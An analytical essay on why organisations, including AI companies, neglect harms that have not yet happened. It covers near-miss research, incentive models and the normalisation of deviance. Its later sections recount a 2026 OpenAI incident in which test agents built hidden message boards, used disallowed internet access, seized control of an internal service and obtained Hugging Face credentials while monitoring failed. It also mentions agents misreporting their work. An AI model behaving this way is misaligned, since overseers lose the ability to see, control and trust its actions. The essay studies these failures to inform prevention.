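Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that near misses often make managers feel safer. They define a near miss as an event in which chance helped to avert a failure. Managers see that nothing went wrong and count the event as a success, when it should raise their concern by showing that the harm can happen.

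In one of their experiments, students made daily operating decisions in a simulation where wheels could be damaged, and their earnings depended on the result. All the students received the same failure data, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses and went on to make riskier choices. Dillon and Tinsley explain this by distinguishing the risk people calculate from the risk they feel. The paragraph gave the students no reason to change their calculation, but it made the same odds feel less threatening. Although the information about near misses was a warning, it opened the gap between belief and salience described earlier.

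In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Dillon, Tinsley and a colleague found that people took more risk when they thought of a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and were more careful when they thought of it as one that almost happened. Both descriptions can be accurate. A near miss justifies some extra confidence only if a safeguard, rather than luck, prevented the accident. Often a company cannot tell which it was without an investigation, and people who feel reassured are unlikely to ask for one.

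Peter Madsen worked with Dillon and Tinsley to look for the same pattern in real organisations. Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015) describes their account of complacency, in which decision-makers turn established practice into routine and search less for improvements. The American airlines in their study learned well from accidents but ignored too many near misses. They had plenty to learn from, since crews make at least one potentially hazardous error on 68 per cent of commercial flights, according to *Airlines aren't learning enough from near misses, research says* (2016). This is better evidence about companies than any experiment on students, but it comes from an industry that has investigated accidents for decades. An AI developer has a much shorter history and could do better or worse.

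### Ease of recall and psychological distance

Explanations of why people neglect remote dangers often cite availability, the idea that people judge how common something is partly by how easily examples come to mind. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed it in 1973. In one of their experiments, people heard a list of men's and women's names in which the names of one sex were more famous but slightly fewer. Most people wrongly thought the list had more names of that sex.

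Other researchers have since reproduced that result. In another of the 1973 demonstrations, Tversky and Kahneman found that people overestimate how often certain letters come first in a word rather than third, and attributed this to the ease of recalling words by their first letter. But Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer reported in 1998 that availability did not predict how people judge the positions of letters. The general idea of availability has reasonable support, but it does not explain every error attributed to it.

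The availability heuristic predicts low concern about a harm that has never happened, because nobody can recall an instance of it. But people can also recall scenes from films, which makes a robot uprising easier to picture than a model that quietly alters the results of its own safety tests. Availability may therefore misdirect a company's attention among unseen harms as much as it reduces the total attention they receive.

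The other idea is psychological distance. In Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman's construal level theory, people think more abstractly about things that are far off in time or space, happen to people unlike themselves, or are unlikely. A harm from a future AI system is distant in most of these ways, so the theory predicts that people will think of it in general terms and overlook practical details.

This prediction has replicated badly. In *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments in 78 laboratories with 11,775 participants. They measured abstraction by asking people to choose whether to describe an action by its purpose or by how it is done. For distance in time, the effect fell from 0.92 standard deviations in the original study to 0.08 in the replication. For distance in space, it fell from 0.55 to 0.04. The experiment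 on likelihood, in which people imagined helping a friend move house if the friend got a job, found an effect of 0.03. Distance between people had an effect opposite to the one predicted, but it disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the more positive wording of the abstract answers.

Defenders of the theory replied in *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* that many participants were inattentive or were not native speakers of the language they were tested in, and that some of the ways of creating distance were weak or confusing. They also report a new study that did find an effect of time. The complaint about attention has some merit, since 17 per cent of the participants failed a question about the instructions they had just read. Even so, the sample was large enough that an effect close to the original size should have shown up. At present the theory is a poor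 basis for explaining why a company neglects a risk.

*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether people care less about harms that feel remote, a question the replication did not address. Its AI system helped people write a story in which a policy risk disrupted their own lives. In one experiment, with 1,007 adults, the risk was a 14-month wait for a specialist after cuts to training grants. In the other, with 894, it was a cyberattack on satellites. Compared with reading a story by an expert, writing one made the risk feel closer by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. Support for action rose by 0.54 standard deviations in the satellite experiment but only 0.16 in the one on science funding.

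People can therefore come to feel that a risk is much closer without changing their minds about what to do. In the science experiment, participants who already knew something about research funding hardly changed their views. Safety staff and executives at an AI company know their subject well, so their views may also be hard to change this way.

### Evidence from people who work with AI

People in the debate over AI often complain about complacency. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of opinions about AI risk, groups together six speakers who made this complaint, and their arguments include the claim that people are complacent because there has been no catastrophe. There is less evidence on whether the people who build AI become complacent for this reason.

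Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, two thirds of them academics, for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. Seventy-seven per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 42 per cent agreed that artificial general intelligence, which Field defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists, was too far away to be worth worrying about. These figures add up to more than 100, so at least about a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both statements. They may have had other catastrophes in mind, or they may have thought concern was right in principle but felt no need to act on it yet.

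The least concerned experts in the survey were the least familiar with ideas from safety research. Field suggests teaching those ideas more clearly, but people who are already worried probably read more about safety, so concern could lead to familiarity as well as the reverse. Only about 10 per cent of those invited took part, and 16 per cent of respondents worked in industry.

Experts may also express serious concern when asked about a particular risk. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, one participant wrote that mitigations would make a catastrophe from misaligned AI less likely but would still leave a "non-trivial" risk. However, the experiments on experience give reason to doubt that beliefs stated in a questionnaire will determine choices made after a long period without incident.

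In the closest study of experience with AI itself, *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) showed 73 experienced users of AI agents a range of failures, such as an agent exceeding its authority or misreporting what it had done. Participants who had experienced a failure thought it was easier to notice than did those who found it plausible but had not experienced it. Experience may have taught them what to look for. But people can report only the failures they noticed, so any they missed are absent from the comparison.

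The same participants thought the most severe failures were the hardest to notice. If they are right, and the same is true inside AI companies, a clean record is weaker evidence against the most severe failures than against milder ones.

### Learning from one event or none

An organisation that cannot safely wait for more events has to learn more from the few it has had. In *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) describe two ways to do this. One is to experience an event more richly, by recording more of its details and asking people with different jobs and interests to interpret it. The other is to simulate experience, by working through events that nearly happened and histories that could have happened.

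OpenAI could treat the July 2026 escape as one incident with limited damage, or it could look at each point where events might have gone differently and ask what would have happened if, for example, the models had reached a hospital's systems or nobody had noticed for a month. The second approach gives staff many cases to think about, but they imagine those cases based on their own assumptions, and a team that expects good outcomes will tend to imagine good outcomes. March and colleagues also point to a tension between agreeing on what an event meant and interpreting it correctly. A company needs some agreement before it can act, but the interpretation everybody can accept may be a comfortable one, even if it is wrong.

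Some events are hard to learn from because they fit no existing category. Garud, Dunbar and Bartel (2010) observe in *Dealing with Unusual Experiences* that people tend to carry on as normal after such events, while anyone who senses that something is wrong has to prove it at short notice. This happened before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. NASA had grown used to foam falling from the shuttle in flight, a case of the normalisation of deviance. Garud et al. suggest that staff collect and retell accounts of odd events, so that colleagues who meet something similar have a precedent.

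Ordinary work also provides evidence. The Flight Safety Foundation (2022) urges airlines to study everyday flights as well as accidents, because slow changes can go unnoticed until something goes wrong. AI companies are well placed to do the same. They launch few models, but each one carries out an enormous number of tasks, and the company can record much of what the model does.

Suppose a harm requires three separate steps, each of which a model takes in one task out of 100. If the steps are independent, all three occur together once in a million tasks. A company that reviews 10,000 tasks has a 99 per cent chance of finding no instance of the harm, but it should find each step about 100 times. From those counts, it can tell that the harm is possible and estimate how often to expect it. The steps may well be correlated, since a model that gets around one restriction to finish a task is probably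 more likely to get around the next. In that case the harm is more common than one in a million, and reviewers should look for tasks in which two of the steps occur together.

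## Why preventing an unseen harm earns little reward

Somebody has to read those 10,000 tasks and count the steps. If the count leads to a safeguard that works, the harm doesn't occur, and that person has little to show for the effort. A colleague who spent the same months improving the model can point to the improvement.

Suppose one company has a 1 per cent chance of a severe incident at each launch, and a second company pays for safeguards that cut the chance to 0.1 per cent. Over 50 launches, the first has a 60 per cent chance of avoiding an incident and the second has a 95 per cent chance, so there is about a 58 per cent chance that both avoid one. In that case the two companies have the same record, even though the second was much safer. A manager who judged safety work by that record would see no reason to pay for the second company's safeguards.

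### Two tasks and one working day

In most earlier economic models of incentive pay, the worker had only one task, so paying more for it increased effort. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modeled a worker with several tasks and found that pay also directs the worker's attention among them. They discussed a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and speaking and writing well.

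In a version with two tasks, let *t*₁ be the effort a person puts into making a model more capable and *t*₂ the effort they put into preventing harm. The rewards per unit of effort are *a*₁ and *a*₂, and they include praise, promotion and personal satisfaction as well as money. The burden of this effort on the person is ½*t*₁² + ½*t*₂² + *k t*₁*t*₂, where *k* measures how far the two tasks compete for time. When *k* is positive, doing more of one task makes the other more tiring.

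People keep adding effort to a task until the next unit costs them as much as it earns. This gives two equations, *a*₁ = *t*₁ + *k t*₂ and *a*₂ = *t*₂ + *k t*₁. Solving them for prevention gives:

*t*₂ = (*a*₂ − *k a*₁) / (1 − *k*²)

The reward for capability has a minus sign in front of it. In the table, *k* is 0.5 and the reward for prevention is 0.4 throughout.

| Reward for capability (*a*₁) | Effort on capability (*t*₁) | Effort on prevention (*t*₂) |
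|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0 |

The reward for prevention stays at 0.4 throughout this example. A company could truthfully tell its staff that it values safety as much as ever, even as a rising reward for better models ended the safety work. To get prevention back to 0.27 when capability earns 0.8, the company would have to raise the reward for prevention to 0.6.

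A company can reward prevention only if it can tell who prevented the harm. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that when a company cannot measure a task, the only way to encourage it through pay is to reward the competing task less. In the two-task version, if the company can measure capability work exactly but cannot measure prevention, the best reward for capability work is *B*₁ − *k B*₂. Here *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values to the company of one more unit of capability and of prevention, and *k* is the amount of prevention displaced by each extra unit of capability work. If *B*₁ is 1 and *k* is 0.5, the best reward for capability is 0.5 when prevention is equally valuable, and zero when prevention is worth twice as much.

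Fixed pay relies on staff doing some prevention without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy work up to a point and will divide that much effort among tasks as their employer asks. In their example, a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes remodelling on time, but not the builder's attention to detail. If attention to detail is essential, the owner does best to pay a fixed sum with no bonus for finishing on time.

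An AI company that competes for researchers is unlikely to pay them the same whether or not their models improve. Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy is to separate the jobs, so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and another does the rest. A dedicated safety team is one way to do this. But the people building the model still have to do some of the prevention, such as reporting odd behaviour during training or waiting a day for a check to finish. The safety team also needs computing power, which it may have to request from managers whose own rewards depend on capability.

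The model also allows *k* to be negative, which means the two tasks help each other. For example, training an agent to follow instructions properly makes it more useful and less likely to break out of its limits. With *k* at −0.5, raising the reward for capability from 0.4 to 0.8 increases prevention from 0.80 to 1.07. Higher rewards for capability therefore do the most damage to safety work that has no commercial use, including much of the preparation for harms that no customer has encountered.

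### Credit for the rescue

An engineer at a car company told Repenning and Sterman (2001) that "nobody ever gets credit for fixing problems that never happened", which became the title of their paper. They had spent a decade on more than a dozen case studies, in industries from semiconductors to oil, to learn why programmes to improve how companies work so often fail.

"Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened" (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) describes a feedback loop. A team's output depends on how many hours it works and how good its methods and equipment are. When output falls short of the target, managers can press people to work harder, which helps at once, or give them time to improve their methods, which helps after months or years. Most managers choose to press. Staff first give up breaks and evenings, then cut the time they spend on maintenance, training and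 documentation. Output rises because the neglected equipment keeps running for a while. When the equipment begins to fail, output drops below the target again, and managers press harder.

Managers seldom learn that pressing workers for more output cuts into training and improvement, because the pressure appears to work. In one of Repenning and Sterman's illustrations, a manager who needs six more hours of production a week from each worker applies pressure and gets them. Each worker finds two of those hours by cutting idle time and four by skipping training and improvement work. The manager cannot see what was skipped, so he concludes that each worker had been slacking for six hours a week, three times the real figure, and is more willing to apply pressure next time.

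The habit then spreads through promotion. Companies reward people who rescue failing projects at the last minute, and these people rise to senior posts and favour others like themselves. A project leader told Repenning and Sterman that he had risen this way. Staff also learn to hide problems. Engineers at one company called their weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because each of them hid known defects, hoping that somebody else's would come out first.

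The loop can also run the other way. A team that improves its methods meets its targets more easily and has more time for further improvement. Repenning and Sterman saw this in a few companies, where managers deliberately spent the time they saved on more improvement.

These were studies of productivity, and preparing for an unseen harm is probably harder to sustain than improving productivity. In a factory, skipped maintenance eventually causes defects that managers can count. An AI company that skips preparation for a harm that has never happened sees no fall in output, so nothing prompts it to reconsider until the harm happens. An OpenAI engineer who extended the monitoring after the July 2026 escape could cite the escape as a reason, while an engineer who asked for the same monitoring that spring could only have argued that it might be needed.

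Managers can also hide hazards that their own staff have found. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, studied past disasters for lessons about AI and concluded that incentives shift effort towards making a system do more, because risk assessment seems to add cost and delay. Under business pressure, Boeing suppressed many safety activities for a new subsystem in its 737 MAX airliner. It argued to regulators that the subsystem's success in a military tanker was enough evidence, but the airliner's version differed in important ways that nobody explained to pilots, and fatal accidents followed.

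Kroll and colleagues would object to using their work to support attention to unseen harms. They reject questions about the risks of hypothetical future AI, especially when those questions distract from how risks arise in real systems. Their cases do suggest that a company unable to act on hazards its engineers have documented will do no better with hazards that exist only in a threat model. But the incentives they describe affect work on both kinds of hazard, so a company that started rewarding people for reporting known faults would probably also hear more about possible ones.

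### Reasons not to know

Staff may also avoid thinking about a risk because it is unpleasant. In *Groupthink*, Bénabou (2013) models when one person's avoidance will spread to others. Members of a group working on a joint project all receive the same bad news about it. Each can accept the news and stop, or explain it away and carry on. In the model, people feel hope and dread about the future, so accepting bad news hurts immediately. Denial spares them the dread but leads them to put effort into a project that will fail.

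Suppose the bad news is true and each member of the group will lose 5 if the others carry on. A member who accepts the news has nothing to dread if the others are realists, because they will stop too. But if the others deny it, that member expects to lose 5 and can't prevent it. The truth is then more painful to accept, so the member is more tempted to deny it as well. The same group can therefore settle into realism or denial on the same evidence.

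Denial limits itself when it benefits other people. If colleagues overrate a decent product and work harder on it, everyone gains from their effort, and a realist in the group finds the truth easier to bear. Bénabou separates harmful groupthink from useful morale on this basis. He also finds that beliefs pass down a hierarchy, because leaders affect their subordinates' prospects more than the reverse. In another version of the model, people avoid seeking information, as a company might by putting off a test whose result it feared. This avoidance spreads when it adds to the risks that others bear.

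The evidence for this in individuals is fairly good. Bénabou cites experiments in which people learned how their IQ ranked against others'. They adjusted their beliefs too little after bad news, and a significant fraction paid to avoid learning their exact score. Evidence about organisations is thinner. Bénabou acknowledged that nobody had formally studied motivated belief across a whole firm, and relied on case studies and official inquiries. During the housing bubble of the 2000s, middle managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely than property lawyers to buy a house at the peak. They risked their own money, so they probably believed in the boom and were not just paid to promote it.

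What staff at AI companies said in 2026 does not fit this account of denial well. The account would seem to predict denial among employees who expect colleagues and rivals to carry on regardless, since they have a great deal to dread and little power to prevent it. But when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly resigned that September over the dangers of AI, a colleague wrote in a group chat that this was what they had all been saying, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the same company, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Connor Leahy, of the campaign group ControlAI, said people had kept quiet because they were afraid of seeming alarmist.

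These people had accepted the bad news and kept it to themselves. An executive who never hears about a worry may act much as if nobody has it. But people can stop keeping quiet faster than they can stop denying a problem, because one person who speaks up shows the others that they are not alone. Several researchers at other companies went public within days of Coxon doing so.

Some senior people may be better described as in denial. Staff at several frontier developers told Madison Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, 2026). The executives may be weighing things that their staff do not see. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both warned publicly about grave harm, so they cannot simply be refusing to acknowledge the risks.

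Bénabou's model gives a company a reason to protect dissenters before it needs them. Once bad news arrives, everyone in the group may prefer to silence the person who brings it.

### Who pays for harm and who pays for delay

This section has so far described companies that want prevention but fail to reward it. A company may also want too little prevention, because most victims of a severe AI harm would be outside it.

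The earlier test for preparing now weighed the expected damage from waiting against the expected waste. If the company bears only a share *s* of the damage, its private test becomes:

*s p*(1−*f*)*D* > (1−*p*)*c*

In the earlier example, with *f* at one third, the left side is 3.33 times *s* and the right side is 2.85. The company will therefore prepare only if it bears more than about 86 per cent of the damage. A release that led to a biological attack would mostly kill people who had never dealt with the company. A catastrophe that killed everyone would also kill the company's leaders, which gives them some incentive for care, but they would have no selfish reason to weigh the other eight billion lives against the company's profits.

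Delay, by contrast, costs the company a lot. Suppose that preparing costs 3 and also lets a rival take business worth 5. The company then treats *c* as 8, which raises the right side to 7.6, and it will put off preparing even if it would bear all the damage. Much of that 5 is not a loss to society, because the rival gains it.

Trout argues that competition encourages some safety work. Chatbots that invent facts put off banks and other cautious customers, so the company that fixes the problem will win business. Work on preventing rare catastrophes brings no such advantage. When it produces a useful technique, rivals can often copy that technique without paying for the research. Start-ups have a further reason to neglect this work, because they are more likely to fail by falling behind and losing their investors than through a disaster that may never happen.

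As evidence of neglect, Trout cites a survey in which 70 per cent of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority. When the question listed biased decisions among its examples of safety research, the same share wanted a higher priority, but fewer chose "much more". Trout infers that catastrophic risks are the neglected part. The change of wording is weak evidence for this, and the survey didn't measure what companies spent. Trout also works for an AI insurer and proposes compulsory insurance as the remedy.

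*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, September 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years. At the time, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at valuations of trillions of dollars, which they could justify only by continually offering better models.

### Does the race excuse inattention?

A company can accept all of this and still argue that it cannot solve the problem alone. If it delays, its rivals will carry on, and it will lose its lead without making anyone safer. If those rivals are more careless, the world will be worse off. On this view, no company should delay until the others do. Anthropic relied on a version of this argument when it revised its safety framework in 2026.

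The companies faced real obstacles to slowing down together, including, according to the Irish Times, planned share offerings, the fear that an agreement between competitors would break antitrust law, and Chinese start-ups with competitive models. Altman told OpenAI's staff in September 2026 that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. Amodei then published an essay calling for slower progress, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported it. This is how companies would behave if each wanted all of them to slow down but dared not go first. But an offer to slow down if everyone else does commits a company to nothing until everyone else agrees. A sincere company would also be working on the obstacles, for example by asking the competition authorities what sort of agreement they would allow.

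A developer that slows down can reduce the total risk of catastrophe even if its rival does not. Suppose two developers each have an independent 4 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, which makes the chance of at least one catastrophe 7.8 per cent. If one developer slows down and cuts its own chance to 1 per cent, the total falls to about 5 per cent. The rival's chance would have to rise from 4 to about 6.9 per cent to cancel out this reduction. That could happen if customers and investors moved to the rival and it used their money to go faster.

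The argument against slowing down is more convincing if the danger comes from whichever company first builds a system beyond human control, because another company could then create the same danger. It is much less convincing for escapes from test environments, because a developer that pauses to repair its own environment removes a danger it was creating.

Even where the argument succeeds, it applies only to slowing down. A company that cannot slow down alone can still find out how dangerous its models are, protect them from theft, record its incidents and study how outsiders could verify a joint slowdown. It may need to do more of this than a company with no rivals, because it has to recognise when a joint slowdown has become urgent and have evidence that will persuade its rivals.

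Paying attention to risks slows a company down when it takes enough resources. A competitor without monitoring like OpenAI's could spend the computing power on a better model. Competition can therefore justify cutting back on the most resource-intensive safety work. It does not justify ignoring a test result or leaving no one responsible for a risk, because neither would save enough time to affect the race.

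Each of the two leading companies has slowed down on its own. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August 2026, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills in November that the company had delayed initial training of a recent model to allow for more security. Both remained leaders, but the delays were short, so they show little about what a company would lose by pausing for a year.

### What AI companies reward

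Most of the direct evidence comes from staff. The Reuters journalist Deepa Seetharaman described video testimonies that current and former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researchers gave to Palisade Research, an AI safety non-profit (*Les chercheurs en IA mettent en garde les entreprises*, September 2026). The researchers said the labs valued people who built new models more than people who urged caution. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, a research engineer at OpenAI, said the labs should be moving very carefully but were instead racing more or less blindfolded.

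If they are right, *a*₁ is well above *a*₂ at these companies, at least when the reward is esteem. But Palisade collected testimony from people who wanted to raise an alarm, and staff who thought the rewards were fair had no reason to take part. The testimonies are also impressions, so a stronger test would be to compare the promotions and pay of people who built models with those of equally experienced people who worked on safety.

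In November, Mills reported on the debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic, using more than two dozen sources. Researchers and other employees with direct knowledge of the unreleased models feared that executives would choose profits over safety. There were enough of them that the fear is probably not limited to a few malcontents, but it is a prediction, and the companies dispute it. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold models back even when that was costly.

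The best-known case of a broken promise of resources began in July 2023, when OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much cleverer than themselves. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. In May 2024, after both its leaders had left, OpenAI disbanded the team and said other groups would continue the work. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI had never delivered the promised share and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests.

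Even if OpenAI had kept its pledge, the safety team's share of the company's computing power would have shrunk as the total grew. A fifth of what a company owned in 2023 is only 2 per cent of its total after tenfold growth. The safety team also had nothing to sell and no disaster to point to, while a team with a product to launch could say exactly what it would do with the same machines.

Few recent figures show what developers spend on safety. Jensen Huang has said that most labs put 80 per cent of their effort into capability, but this is an outsider's estimate, and his remark concerns testing and verification generally, much of which deals with ordinary faults. OpenAI's estimate of the computing power its monitoring uses is more precise but covers only one safeguard. Companies that want credit for prevention could publish the share of staff and computing power they give to it, so outsiders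 could see whether that share fell before a big launch.

Anthropic has at least told its investors about the risk. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reports that the prospectus for the company's 2026 share offering lists "existential risks to humanity" among the risk factors. Few other companies have probably given investors such a warning. It is good evidence that Anthropic believes the risk is real, since its lawyers are unlikely to have included it for publicity.

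The warning is weaker evidence that the company will act. Under American law, a company selling shares is expected to disclose its material risks, and doing so protects it against claims that it misled investors. Anthropic therefore benefits from the warning even if it does nothing to prevent the harm. Investors bought the shares anyway. They may have thought the risk was small, or reasoned that the value of their shares would not matter if humanity did not survive. An investor who reasons that way has no financial motive to press the company about that risk, but has plenty of motive to press it about smaller disasters that the stock market would survive.

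### Where care does pay

A company that causes a disaster can damage its whole industry, which gives its rivals a reason to care how it behaves. Trout recounts that after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American nuclear operators realised the public would blame all of them for the next one. They set up an institute that inspects plants, grades them and relies mainly on peer pressure to get improvements. The industry's mutual insurer covers only the institute's members and uses the inspections when setting its prices. Trout considers this an unusually effective case of self-regulation, though one that depends on a federal regulator that can revoke licences.

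The operators did this only after an accident. They also hid information to protect their reputations. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the plant's manufacturer, embarrassing details about both companies began to come out, and other plant owners pressed them to settle. A company protects its reputation by avoiding scandal, which it can do by preventing accidents or by keeping them quiet.

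Customers punish failures they can see. People who use a chatbot every day soon find out whether it makes things up, and a business that loses files because of an AI agent's mistake will look for another supplier. But even businesses have trouble judging how likely a model is to fail in a rare and disastrous way, so they cannot easily pay more for one that is less likely to.

Liability covers some harms that customers overlook, because victims can sue even if they never bought anything. Huang has said that a developer whose model caused serious damage would face "incredible" civil and criminal liability. Trout took $20 billion as roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. The largest technology companies could easily pay that much themselves, but several of the start-ups of 2025 probably could not. Existing insurance policies generally exclude or cap catastrophic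 losses, so a developer would have to pay for much of the damage itself. This gives its owners a reason to prevent large harms that the company could still afford to pay for.

Attracting and keeping staff may be the most promising of these rewards, because employees can resign over a harm that has not happened, as Coxon did. Californian law makes it easy for researchers to join a competitor, and a developer with a reputation for recklessness could lose people it would struggle to replace. Some staff are now organising, and one group, the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, aims to help employees hold their companies to their safety commitments.

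Employees have shown that they can make a company reverse a decision. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days. Employees have not yet used this power to hold a company to a long delay, which could reduce the value of their own shares.

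## When early signs appear and are explained away

Weak rewards for prevention help explain why companies do not look for early signs of danger, but they explain less well why people who have seen such a sign let the work continue.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how early signs of danger were explained away before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. On the night of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, urged NASA not to launch the next morning. The forecast was below freezing, and they feared that the cold could make the O-rings sealing the boosters fail. Managers overruled them. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts.

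NASA engineers had openly recorded erosion of the shuttle's O-rings in earlier years. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, write that people at NASA took each safe return as further evidence that the shuttle could fly with the problem. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. When people repeatedly depart from a safety norm and no disaster follows, they eventually come to see the departure as normal.

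In Vaughan's account, the people who approved the launch were competent, knew about the erosion, and sincerely believed the launch was safe. They were not what researchers call "amoral calculators", managers who knowingly break a norm because they decide the gain is worth the danger. Heavier penalties might deter a calculating manager, and better reporting would help people who lack the facts, but neither does much for people who have the facts and have stopped finding them alarming.

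### Four mechanisms

Barkett and colleagues take four mechanisms from the research on organisational failure. One is production pressure, which makes safety checks look like delay. Challenger's launch had already been delayed several times, and by the night of the teleconference the engineers had to prove that launching was unsafe, when NASA should have required proof that it was safe.

Past success leads people to treat the absence of disaster as proof of safety. NASA did so even though its flights were coming back with damaged seals, and it counted those flights as successes.

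Structural secrecy occurs when an ordinary division of labour keeps information from the people who need it, even though nobody is hiding anything. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators dealt with small faults informally because they could not treat every one as a crisis. Much of what they knew never reached anyone with the authority to act on it.

Oversight becomes less independent when inspectors grow close to the people they inspect. Boeing employees did much of the 737 MAX safety analysis that the American aviation regulator was supposed to oversee, and the regulator's managers overruled their own engineers' objections.

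Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found these dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. They argue that all four are at work in AI companies too, but accept that the evidence so far also fits companies that are learning under difficult conditions.

### Eight weeks of signs at OpenAI

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 is a good test of the theory, because OpenAI has published a dated account of it. OpenAI disclosed in its August technical report that in late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board to communicate with other agents, and also saw internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. Nearly six weeks after these observations, the leaders responding to a security incident caused by the agents did not know about the message board.

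Structural secrecy fits this step well because one group had information that another group needed. It would fit less well if the team had passed on what it saw and someone senior had decided it could wait.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to agents taking a hacking test. The agents were using an internal service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

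This step looks the most like normalisation, because people who understood much of what was happening let it continue. But Vaughan described a habit that formed over many flights, and this was one decision. The responders may have thought odd network activity was normal in a test of hacking ability. Their reasons are not public, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's report contained essentially none of its employees' reasoning. Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether earlier uneventful tests had reassured the responders.

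Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy activity knocked the internal service offline. The next day, responders found that somebody or something had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service down, withdrew the agents' credentials, repaired the weaknesses it had found and rebuilt the service. Its staff had identified the message board eight days earlier, but the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents still did not know it existed. This is another example of structural secrecy, even though the people involved probably worked quite close together.

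OpenAI approved a restart on 7 July, and researchers launched tens of thousands of agents. A new message board appeared on 8 July. The company had treated the incident as a software flaw and had repaired it. That explains the restart more simply than production pressure does, though pressure may have hastened it. Had the company seen the incident as models looking for ways around their limits, it would have expected them to look for another way.

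None of the four mechanisms quite covers this mistake, which is closer to Ocasio's point that people attend to problems for which their organisation has a category. OpenAI acknowledged in its report that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take several specialist teams.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the intruder had affected its data. On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate their agents, but at first they saw no sign of a connection to Hugging Face. They made the link on 20 July, after finding Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the break-in.

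In this last stretch, OpenAI did not know about the deviation and so could not have grown used to it. Its monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the test, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

### Did OpenAI tolerate what it knew?

There is some evidence that executives knew more than this sequence suggests. The New York Times reported in September that two employees had emailed top executives months before the incident, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said no extra security followed. The critic Gary Marcus reproduced the opening of the story in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026).

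This is the best evidence of production pressure in the case, and it suggests that scattered information was not OpenAI's only problem. But the emails were about weak monitoring, not the message board. If the executives understood the danger and kept to the schedule anyway, they were acting more like amoral calculators than like Vaughan's sincere engineers.

Soon after the incident, Mowshowitz argued in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace* that OpenAI should have noticed much sooner, because it already knew that its models escaped from test environments. The company had paused access to its long-running model after such behaviour, which shows that people at OpenAI knew about the danger and did not always treat it as normal.

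The outside investigators could not settle the matter. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, sent three people to OpenAI's offices for six days in total. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers what the agents did and why. The agreement with OpenAI ruled out assessing how well the company's safeguards and its own investigation worked. OpenAI also chose the period to be investigated, which began on 26 June, a month after the team's first sighting. Nearly all the records the investigators reviewed dated from 7 July or later.

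According to a footnote, several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models involved had tended to build unauthorised message boards since at least May. If the researchers knew this in May or June and thought little of it, normalisation would be a much better explanation. But they said this after the incident, once OpenAI had gone back through its records, and it is unclear from the footnote when they found out.

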